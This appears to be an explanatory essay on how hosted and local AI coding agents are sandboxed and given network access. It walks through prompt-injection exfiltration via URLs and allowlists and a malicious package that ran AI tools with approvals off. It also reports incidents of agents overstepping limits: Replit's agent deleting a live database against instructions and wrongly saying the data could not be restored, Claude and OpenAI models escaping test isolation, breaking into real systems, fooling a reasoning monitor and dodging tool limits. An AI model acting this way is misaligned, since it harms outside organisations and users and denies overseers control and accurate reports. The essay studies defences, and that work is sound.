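With this approach, commands run on Linux, so they can't control Mac applications the way the original Open Interpreter could. The agent can also still delete everything in any folder the user allows it to change.

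### Open Interpreter's new version

By June 2026, Open Interpreter's developers had replaced the original Python program in their main repository with a new one written in Rust. The new program is a fork of Codex, meaning a separate project that starts from Codex's source code, and Real Python reports that it includes sandboxing. The volunteers' copy of the Python version is called endolith/open-interpreter, according to the project's notice, which GitPedia reproduces.

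In 2023, Open Interpreter ran code from OpenAI's model outside OpenAI's sandbox. The new version uses OpenAI's agent software, including its sandbox, with open models from other companies. OpenAI doesn't control those models, but its software may still stop their commands from deleting the user's photographs.

Open Interpreter's rewrite shows that a tool can run model-written code locally without giving it access to everything the user's account can reach. It is weaker evidence that the developers changed their minds about OpenAI's restrictions, because Codex already had a sandbox and removing it from the copied code would have taken extra work. The original complaints about upload limits and lost files also don't apply to a sandbox on the user's own disk.

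We also can't tell from the rewrite how many people now run code with limits. A single Codex option, `--yolo` for short, removes both the sandbox and the approval prompts, and anyone can change an open-source fork to do the same. People who prefer the older approach can install the Python version. A sandbox that the user controls does very little to stop a user who wants to cause harm, but it can still prevent many accidents and prompt injections because the model's commands cannot switch it off from inside.

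## How vendors later gave their containers network access

OpenAI opened its containers to the internet in stages, while Open Interpreter's developers were adding a sandbox. In 2023, code in ChatGPT could not contact any other computer. By August 2026, code in one paid version could apparently contact any address, although the ordinary chat version still blocked this. Intermediate stages were possible because a vendor can bring files from the internet into a container without letting the code open connections itself.

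### Four levels of network access

Suppose a user wants a chart of air quality in Los Angeles over the last 20 years. The code needs a public spreadsheet of measurements and a charting package the container lacks.

Without network access, as in the 2023 container, the code can't download either file, so the user has to download both and upload them.

A vendor can instead provide a trusted intermediary, which is software outside the container that fetches files on request. It can supply the package and the spreadsheet the task needs, but the code still can't use an online service, scan a network or upload a file to a stranger.

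The weak point is that the request itself can leak data. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a website receives the full address someone requests and commonly records it. If a prompt injection gets the model to fetch an address ending in `?average=450`, the website's owner learns the average. The intermediary therefore has to control which addresses the model can request as well as what comes back.

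With an allowlist, the code opens its own connections, but only to approved addresses. The package installs if the list includes PyPI, the main public catalogue of Python packages, and the spreadsheet downloads only if someone has approved the website that hosts it. An allowlist prevents scanning and stops code from contacting unknown servers. But the code can also send data, so it could upload stolen files to an approved website where anyone can open an account.

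Open network access lets the code finish the task without any preparation, and also use any other online service. The container still separates the code from the user's laptop.

| Level | Install the package | Download the spreadsheet | What the network still blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only if the user uploads it | Only if the user uploads it | Everything |
| Trusted intermediary | Yes, if the intermediary offers it | Yes, if the intermediary accepts the address | Direct connections of any kind |
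| Allowlist | Yes, if the list includes the catalogue | Only if the list includes the website | Connections to unlisted addresses |
| Open | Yes | Yes | Nothing |

### How ChatGPT's container got packages and downloads

Custom GPTs provided the first route for files from the internet into the container. Their builders could add actions, which let ChatGPT call an outside service during a conversation. In a July 2024 note collected in *32 posts tagged “code-interpreter”*, Willison described a GPT that could install Python packages from PyPI, which he had not thought possible.

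The developer Nico Ritschel had noticed that an action could return up to ten files, which ChatGPT saved on a disk that Code Interpreter could read. His web service fetched a package and split it into 9.5-megabyte pieces if it was too large. ChatGPT then followed Ritschel's instructions to join the pieces and install the package.

The container was still offline, but the intermediary belonged to Ritschel, so OpenAI did not control what it fetched. An action also sends a request to the outside service, so a malicious GPT could have collected whatever the model put in that request.

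In March 2025, Willison wrote that OpenAI's Code Interpreter had received very few upgrades in the two years after its release. In *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (January 2026), he reported what he called a massive upgrade, which he found in a free account as well as his own. OpenAI had not documented it, so he worked out the details by experiment.

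ChatGPT could now run commands directly in Bash, a widely used Linux shell, instead of having to start them from Python. It could also write and run programs in ten more languages, including JavaScript, Java and Go.

Code in the container still could not open outside connections, but it could install packages. OpenAI had configured the installation tools to request packages from an address inside its own network. A service there supplied copies of packages from PyPI and npm, the equivalent catalogue for JavaScript. One setting in the container labelled the network `caas_packages_only`.

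A new tool called `container.download` let ChatGPT save other files in the container. When Willison asked for 20 years of air quality data for Los Angeles, ChatGPT found a public spreadsheet, downloaded it with the tool and analysed it with Python.

Willison tested whether a prompt injection could use this tool to leak private data. He asked ChatGPT to make up a web address with extra information at the end and download from it. The download failed with an error that the address had not appeared earlier in the conversation. ChatGPT's separate tool for opening web pages accepted a short made-up address, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained earlier parts of the conversation.

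Willison concluded that the design was probably safe, though he wondered how it would hold up against an experienced security researcher. The short address is a reason for some caution, because an attacker might be able to leak a long text a few characters at a time, and Willison's tests don't show whether the filter would detect this.

By late August, one part of the upgrade, package installation, no longer seemed to work in ordinary ChatGPT conversations, and Willison complained again about the lack of published changes.

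### ChatGPT Work

In June 2026, OpenAI gave users Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts ChatGPT further. It replaces live web pages with stored copies, according to *OpenAI launches Lockdown Mode to block prompt injection attacks* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it also turns off deep research and agent mode, two features in which ChatGPT works through longer tasks.

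A month later, on 9 July, OpenAI released ChatGPT Work, which has far more access and is meant for tasks that end in a finished product, such as a report or a spreadsheet. Willison (2026) distinguishes two versions in *Understanding ChatGPT Work*. One runs in the cloud, and people use it through the ChatGPT website or phone app. The other is part of the desktop app and works directly on the user's computer, much like Codex. Both require a subscription of at least $20 a month.

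Willison found internet access for code the most exciting feature of the cloud version. Users can set an allowlist, but he found that the default "appears to be open to all". ChatGPT could copy a project from GitHub, install the packages it needed and use them to contact other websites. In ordinary chat, OpenAI's proxy (a server that relays network traffic) still blocked all of this.

The cloud version also gives code more to work with. Shlok (2026) reports in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* that each task runs in an isolated virtual machine, with 20 gigabytes of memory and a 64-gigabyte disk for Pro subscribers. Work also keeps files between sessions, whereas ordinary chat gives every conversation a fresh file system. By the end of August, Willison had 171 folders from earlier sessions.

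The open connection still seemed to be in use that autumn. In an October note in *208 posts tagged “chatgpt”*, Willison described telling ChatGPT to copy a GitHub project and check it every hour until a new version of Python appeared. He didn't name the mode, but in August Work was the only one that could do this.

Organisations can opt out of network access. OpenAI's *Managing workspace settings in ChatGPT Enterprise*, which was current in December 2026, lists separate permissions for the cloud and local versions of Work. Chico State's *Overview of ChatGPT Edu Workspace Settings* shows another setting, "Network Access for Code", which the university keeps off to reduce security threats.

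Most ChatGPT users probably still had the older restriction in the summer of 2026. Shlok cites a report that Work and Codex together passed 10 million users in about three weeks, when ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users. Even if all 10 million used the cloud version of Work, they would be only about 1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

### What other vendors chose

Anthropic launched Claude's container in September 2025 with limited internet access. According to Willison, Claude can install packages from PyPI and npm and copy projects from GitHub, but its allowlist includes very little else. In the air quality task, Claude's code could install the charting package but probably not download the spreadsheet, unless someone had put a copy on GitHub.

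OpenAI's Codex is stricter by default than ChatGPT Work. In the cloud version, OpenAI keeps the agent offline unless users turn on internet access, citing "elevated security and safety risks". They can allow every address, write their own allowlist or start from a preset of about 70 domains that programmers commonly need.

That preset is looser than it might seem, because it includes github.com, google.com and azure.com, where strangers can store data. Users can reduce the risk by allowing only GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which programs normally use to retrieve information. Codex then blocks POST requests, the usual way to send a file, but the address in a GET request can still contain some data.

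Other companies that host coding agents also differ on how much internet access to allow by default. GitHub restricts its Copilot cloud agent with a firewall and a recommended allowlist, partly to prevent code leaks. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, gives its cloud agents internet access by default and lets customers restrict it.

| Hosted environment | Date | Default network access for code |
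|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | January 2026 | Trusted intermediary for packages and public files |
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | August 2026 | Direct connections blocked, and package installation apparently gone |
| ChatGPT Work in the cloud | August 2026 | Apparently open |
| Claude's container | Since September 2025 | Short allowlist |
| Codex in the cloud | Undated guide | None after setup |
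| GitHub Copilot cloud agent | Undated guide | Allowlist |
| Cursor cloud agents | Undated guide | Open |

Claude Code also has cloud sessions, and Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* explains that users can choose how much network access each environment gets. They can also store keys that a session can use but not read, as in OpenAI's hosted shell.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination, in one agent, of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send information out. An attacker who controls the text can try to make the agent collect the data and send it to them.

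OpenAI's guide to Codex gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a bug reported on GitHub. The report contains both a command that sends the latest change to the user's code to an outside website and a polite request to run the command and provide the output. Codex runs it while investigating the bug, and the attacker's server receives the data.

Removing any one of the three parts would prevent this theft. If the project were already public, its latest change would not be a secret. If the user had written the bug report, it would not contain a stranger's command. If the container were offline, the command would run but fail.

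Network access is often the easiest of the three to remove, because people use agents to get help with private files, and much of the useful work involves text that somebody else wrote.

The intermediate levels would stop OpenAI's example too. The website in the command is not in Codex's preset allowlist, and the command uses a POST request, which Codex can block separately. But an attacker who knew the preset could send the data to a GitHub account instead. An allowlist works best when it is short and the approved websites do not accept uploads from strangers.

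ChatGPT Work can easily have all three parts at once. Users connect it to their email, calendar and company files, it reads web pages, and its code can apparently contact any address. The AI Wire's *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that Willison's main concern was that OpenAI had not explained how Work defends against prompt injection. He expected Work to use the same automatic review as Codex, but had not seen this confirmed.

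Keeping files between tasks gives an attacker more to steal. Shlok found that the agent does not look through other tasks' folders on its own, but can read and change them when told to. A prompt injection might give that instruction and expose a file from weeks earlier.

Work protects passwords better than an ordinary local agent does. Its web browser runs on a separate service, where the user can take over and type a password without the agent receiving it. OpenAI also keeps a record of which websites the agent may act on. However, Shlok signed in to Google during one task and was still signed in during the next. A prompt injection might therefore get the agent to use an open account without the password, provided the user had allowed the agent to act on that website.

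The trifecta describes data theft, but open network access also permits the scans that the offline container blocked in 2023. OpenAI has to stop those scans by other means, such as the model refusing to write the script or staff noticing the traffic.

### Why OpenAI loosened the restriction

One explanation is that OpenAI had to offer network access or lose users, who could already run a model's code with internet access on their own computers. Shlok lists OpenClaw, an agent that people run on a laptop or a rented server, among the products that Work combines. OpenClaw can install software and keep files between conversations, and Work offers something similar without the setup.

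Free local tools were probably not enough by themselves to make OpenAI abandon its offline rule. Open Interpreter appeared in July 2023, but OpenAI kept its container almost unchanged for about two and a half years afterwards.

Later competitors fit the timing of OpenAI's container upgrade better. By then, Claude Code and Codex had shown how much an agent could do with a shell, and Willison thought the upgrade applied that lesson. Anthropic had also built its own container around Bash the previous September, and it allowed package installation. But Anthropic's container is a hosted service, so any influence it had on OpenAI would be evidence of competition between vendors more than of pressure from local tools.

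The other explanation is that OpenAI had better controls and more reason to use them. In 2023 it could keep the container offline or expose it to the whole internet. By January 2026 it had a package service and a download tool that refused unfamiliar addresses. Together they provided much of the benefit of an internet connection with less risk. OpenAI published its explanation of how web addresses can leak data two days after Willison described the upgrade. Companies also have detailed controls over Work's browser. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, employees cannot approve a website that an administrator has restricted.

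This explains the January upgrade well but is less convincing for Work. In Trajectory Labs' test, some prompt injections still succeeded against Codex with automatic review, and the test involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offered in Work. The test did not cover Work itself, where the success rate could be higher or lower, but the results strongly suggest that prompt injection was still a problem. OpenAI seems to agree, since it introduced Lockdown Mode only a month before Work and still cites security risks as the reason for keeping Codex offline by default in the cloud.

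The difference between Codex and Work is perhaps the most informative evidence. Codex is offline by default, while Work apparently has open network access. Better controls alone don't explain this, because both products come from the same company and Shlok reports that Work runs on Codex's agent software. But their intended users differ. A programmer can be expected to find a network setting and write an allowlist, while someone who wants a finished report may just conclude that the product doesn't work. This suggests that demand for a useful agent is a large part of the reason.

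Demand and competition are hard to separate, because people show what they want partly by using rival products. OpenAI also sells the local alternative now, so a customer who leaves the container for the local version of Work is still OpenAI's customer. In July 2026, Willison quoted Ethan Mollick's advice that the most powerful way to use AI is "to give it access to your computer", through either OpenAI's or Anthropic's desktop app.

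Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has confirmed that Chat and Work will merge by the end of 2026, according to Shlok, although OpenAI's settings for businesses still listed them separately in December. The merger will force OpenAI to decide whether free users also get an open connection. If OpenAI believes its controls have made the block unnecessary, it has little safety reason to exclude free users, but the cost of running a virtual machine for each of them might still deter it.

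## Which failures an offline container would have prevented

Knowing how much harm the network block prevents would make OpenAI's decision about free users easier. Nobody can observe the accidents that ChatGPT's offline container prevented, but incidents elsewhere show what can happen without one. For each incident, the relevant facts are where the code ran, what files, keys and network connections it could access, whether a person approved the harmful step, and what the damage was. The comparison is with ChatGPT's container as it was in 2023.

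### A local agent that emptied a drive

Google released Antigravity, a code editor with a built-in agent, in November 2025. Within about two weeks, a user reported on Reddit that the agent had deleted the contents of his D: drive. According to The Register, the agent was trying to clear a project's cache of temporary files, but it ran a Windows command for removing folders on the top level of the drive instead of the project folder. The command skipped the usual confirmation and the Recycle Bin.

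Antigravity's agent ran on the user's own computer and could change anything on the drive. The user had chosen Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, so nobody approved the command. The details come mainly from the user and the agent messages he posted. Google said at the time that it was investigating.

The same mistake in ChatGPT's container would not have reached the drive, because the container has a separate file system, not because it blocks network access. A sandbox on the user's computer, such as Codex's `workspace-write` mode, could have protected the drive just as well.

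The local sandbox would also have suited the task better, because the cache was on the user's computer and code in a hosted container could not have cleared it.

### A hosted agent that deleted a live database

Replit runs its customers' code on its own servers, so Open Interpreter's developers had suggested it to people who wanted to skip approval prompts. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent when the agent deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

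Lemkin had not approved the deletion. He had repeatedly told the agent to make no changes without permission, but that instruction was only text in the model's input. The agent told him the data could not be restored, but he tried Replit's rollback feature anyway and got the data back.

Replit's hosting kept the agent away from the files on Lemkin's laptop but did not protect the database, because the agent was connected to it and had permission to change it. ChatGPT's 2023 container would have prevented the deletion, since code there could not have connected to the database. The container also could not have run the application Lemkin wanted to build.

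A separate test database would have been a more practical boundary, because the agent could have made the same mistake without touching the live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company was introducing automatic separation between development and live databases.

### A malicious package that used the victim's own agents

Nx is a free toolkit for managing large software projects. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the JavaScript package catalogue, where they stayed for several hours. According to the Nx developers, a script ran automatically when the package was installed and searched the computer for passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

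The script also looked for AI tools the developer had installed, including Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. If it found one, it started the tool with approval prompts switched off and told it to look for files likely to contain secrets. The script then published the results in new repositories on the developer's GitHub account. The security company GitGuardian counted 2,349 distinct secrets in 1,079 of these repositories.

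The victims had approved nothing beyond the installation, and some had not approved even that, because an Nx extension for a popular code editor downloaded the newest version automatically.

In this attack, a malicious installation script started the agent, whereas in a prompt injection the agent starts the harmful command. A sandbox that covered only the agent's commands would not have prevented the thefts, because the script was already running outside it and could read the developer's files without a model. The AI tools gave the attackers a more flexible way to search those files.

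A container would have prevented this only if the package had been installed inside it. The 2023 container could not have downloaded the package. If a user had uploaded it, the script would have found no GitHub account to use and no connection for sending anything out. With an allowlist that included GitHub, the result would have depended on whether the script found a GitHub key in the container.

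### Hacking tests that were online by mistake

AI companies also use sandboxes to test models before releasing them. In one common test, the company gives a model a fictional scenario and asks it to break into a target computer and find secret information.

In 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during these exercises, all built by the same outside partner. According to each prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

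Anthropic is most concerned about an incident in which Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI that 15 systems installed. The model then used credentials leaked from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

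Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and no person approved individual steps. As is standard for these tests, Anthropic had also left off the safeguards against hacking that it includes in its released models.

Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline. That seems right, because code without a network connection cannot publish a package or log in to another company's database. The design called for this isolation, but nobody had checked that it was in place.

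Anthropic also checked whether its other protections would have worked. The classifiers in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model repeatedly wrote that its environment was simulated, and the monitor accepted this. A firewall doesn't have this weakness because it blocks connections regardless of what the model writes.

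Anthropic also could not rely on the model to stop once it had signs that the target was real. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 incident to make this clearer, the model usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying those figures to the real world, but they suggest that isolation was still necessary despite better training.

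In a similar failure, a model Meta was developing hacked another organisation's system after an independent testing company mistakenly left the model with internet access, according to a news report on the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026).

After the first incidents, Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations for other escapes. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various configuration mistakes but had not compromised any outside system. Anthropic found no case of a model breaking through the boundary when an evaluation ran inside its own sandbox software. The main problem at Anthropic was therefore sandboxes that people had set up wrongly.

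### Claude on real websites

A model can also cause trouble through a connection that it is supposed to have. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour:

- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
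- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company described the real-world impact as minimal and considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins.

Even so, Anthropic stopped giving Claude live web access in its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). An offline container would have prevented all four kinds of behaviour on real websites. Looser limits would have been less reliable. An allowlist does not stop a model from submitting a form on an approved website, and the link-shortening cases show that a model may get around a tool that fetches pages for it.

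The suspension has a drawback, because a company cannot fully test how a model behaves on the live web without giving it access. It also covers only evaluations, while Anthropic's staff also use Claude for ordinary work, much of which would be impossible offline.

### How OpenAI came to train its models offline

OpenAI had a more serious failure in July 2026. According to its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI's models got past their isolation controls during internal hacking tests and compromised parts of its research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests but had not instructed them to target Hugging Face. Willison wrote that the model was looking for the answers to its test.

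Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and introduced new monitoring. The monitoring software was to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they had to pause the training run or test.

Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) describes a different gap, which appeared on 20 September in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. An agent was supposed to search a stored copy of the web for a training task, but it found the gap, reached the public internet and used a chatbot there.

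OpenAI acknowledged that its safety case, the written argument that the training was safe, had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". It stopped that training run, then paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The incident happened on 2 September and work resumed on 1 October with stronger safeguards, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*, a Reuters report carried by KSL.

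OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes offline training the rule for the company's most advanced models. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually test the containment. It requires a review before a new model moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

If the containment fails, OpenAI can stop a model through a central system. OpenAI's *Control Room* puts the delay at no more than 35 seconds after someone decides to intervene. If the central system itself breaks down, the models' output also stops.

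That is fast for a large computing system, but at 1,000 addresses a second, the speed assumed earlier for a network scan, a script could try 35,000 addresses in 35 seconds. The delay before the decision may matter more, because under the August procedures an alert and its investigation could together take an hour, long enough to try 3.6 million. Unlike a stop button, which only limits the number of connections, a working network block prevents the first one.

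Researchers have also found flaws in vendors' sandboxes and agent tools. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) confirms that the vendors have since patched several of these flaws.

### Why isolation matters more before release

Outsiders have no copy of an unreleased model, so they cannot use free local tools to get around its isolation. Isolation can therefore restrict even deliberate misuse, the harm that ChatGPT's network block did least to prevent.

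The unreleased version may also be more dangerous than the one customers get. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* notes that models in development may not have finished their safety and alignment training. For a hacking test, the company may also have switched off other safeguards.

This advantage lasts only while the developer controls every copy. Outside testers can run some models before release, and outside testing companies were involved in the mistakes in the Anthropic and Meta incidents. Anthropic now requires such partners to meet certain conditions before they run an unreleased model without its safeguards against hacking. The advantage would also end if someone stole the model, and it shrinks once the public can use another equally capable model.

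For accidents, isolation helps even if a rival has a similar model with full internet access. The rival's accidents do not replace the ones the first company would have caused, so each company that isolates its tests reduces the total.

With these models, escape from the container matters more than the user's option of running code locally. A ChatGPT user in 2023 had to decide to switch to a local tool, but in the September incident OpenAI's agent found the gap in the filter during its task. This is much closer to what people had in mind when they discussed AI boxing. OpenAI and Anthropic both tightened their isolation after their models had reached the internet or misused it. This is better evidence than the GPT-4 case that developers will box a model when they see a reason to, but it is less reassuring about timing, because the strictest rules came after the break-ins.

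### Why incidents give no accident rate

These incidents show how particular failures can happen, but not how much more dangerous a local agent is than a hosted container. Calculating an accident rate requires the number of accidents and the number of sessions in which one could have happened. Lists of incidents usually include only some of the accidents and no count of sessions.

Rashidi cites a review of 290 public reports of misuse across 13 agent frameworks. The rate of misuse can't be calculated from that count alone, because it would be about one in 3,400 if the reports came from a million sessions and about one in 3.4 million if they came from a billion. KSL reports that OpenAI informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, but that doesn't give a rate either without knowing how much the agents were used.

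Publicity also distorts the count. Someone who loses a whole drive may post about it, and journalists may report it. Someone whose uploaded spreadsheet disappears from ChatGPT's container will probably upload it again. Small losses on local computers go unreported too, and if the user runs an open model at home, there may be no vendor with a record of them. A collection of news stories would make local agents look worse because it would favor large losses, but better because it would miss their small ones.

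Anthropic's investigation is unusual because it includes the total number of cases examined. Willison quotes the original count of six harmful runs among 141,006 reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic later found a seventh run and widened its search to roughly 481 million records of model activity, which works out to about one harmful run per 69 million records.

The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, although nearly all of the harmful runs are the same, because Anthropic included a great many records of other work. The first rate covered only hacking tests in which Claude could have had internet access. Neither rate measures exactly how often an accidental connection leads to a break-in, because that would require counting only the hacking tests that were actually online.

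The seven runs also aren't independent pieces of evidence. Four were repetitions of one exercise and attacked the same organisation. One partner had built all the exercises, so a single change in how it configured its tests could have prevented every break-in.

In one controlled experiment covered by Rashidi's survey, agents took harmless but unrequested actions up to 17.1% of the time. That rate depends on the tasks the researchers chose, and people may give their agents quite different work.

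A fair comparison between hosted containers and local agents would need at least these counts:

- sessions in each arrangement, with separate figures for those with and without a sandbox, network access and approval prompts;
- the number of commands or hours in each session, since a ten-hour task offers more chances for an accident than a two-minute one;
- all losses, including small ones and those the user could reverse, with some measure of how serious they were;
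- harm to outsiders, which the user may never learn about.

The tasks would have to be similar too. People may choose a local agent because they want it to change important files, so a higher rate of loss could come partly from the work rather than the lack of a container. Randomly assigning comparable tasks to the two setups would control for this.

Comparing the two arrangements would take a large but not impossible number of sessions. Suppose one in 10,000 sessions causes a loss in one arrangement and two in 10,000 in the other. A study would need roughly 235,000 sessions of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. About 30,000 sessions without a loss would give 95% confidence that an arrangement's true loss rate was below one in 10,000.

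A vendor with millions of users could collect that many hosted sessions quickly. Detecting the losses would be harder, especially on users' own computers. The vendor would have to ask users what had happened or monitor their files, and many users chose a local tool to keep those files private.

### The incidents compared

The last column of the table gives the boundary that would have stopped each failure, assuming that it worked as intended.

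| Incident | Where the code ran | What it could reach | Did a person approve the step? | Damage | Boundary that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Replit's servers | The live database | No; the user had forbidden changes | Deleted database, later restored | A separate test database, or an offline container |
| Nx, August 2025 | Developers' computers | Their files, keys and network | At most the installation | Thousands of exposed secrets | A container around the installation, without keys or a network connection |
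| Antigravity, late 2025 | The user's computer | The whole D: drive | No; prompts were off | Deleted contents of the drive | A separate file system, or a local sandbox limited to the project |
| Claude Mythos 5 hacking test, 2026 | A test environment | The internet, by mistake | No | Malicious package on 15 systems and a break-in at a security company | The network block that the test was supposed to have |
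| OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's test environment | Systems beyond the intended boundary | No | Break-ins at OpenAI and Hugging Face | Stronger isolation, since the existing controls failed |
| OpenAI training run, September 2026 | OpenAI's training environment | A stored copy of the web, then the internet | No | Unauthorised use of a public chatbot | A network block without the DNS gap |
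| Claude on real websites, reported October 2026 | Anthropic's tests and internal use | Live websites | No; Anthropic called the actions unintended | Minimal, according to Anthropic | A network block, though some of the work needs the web |
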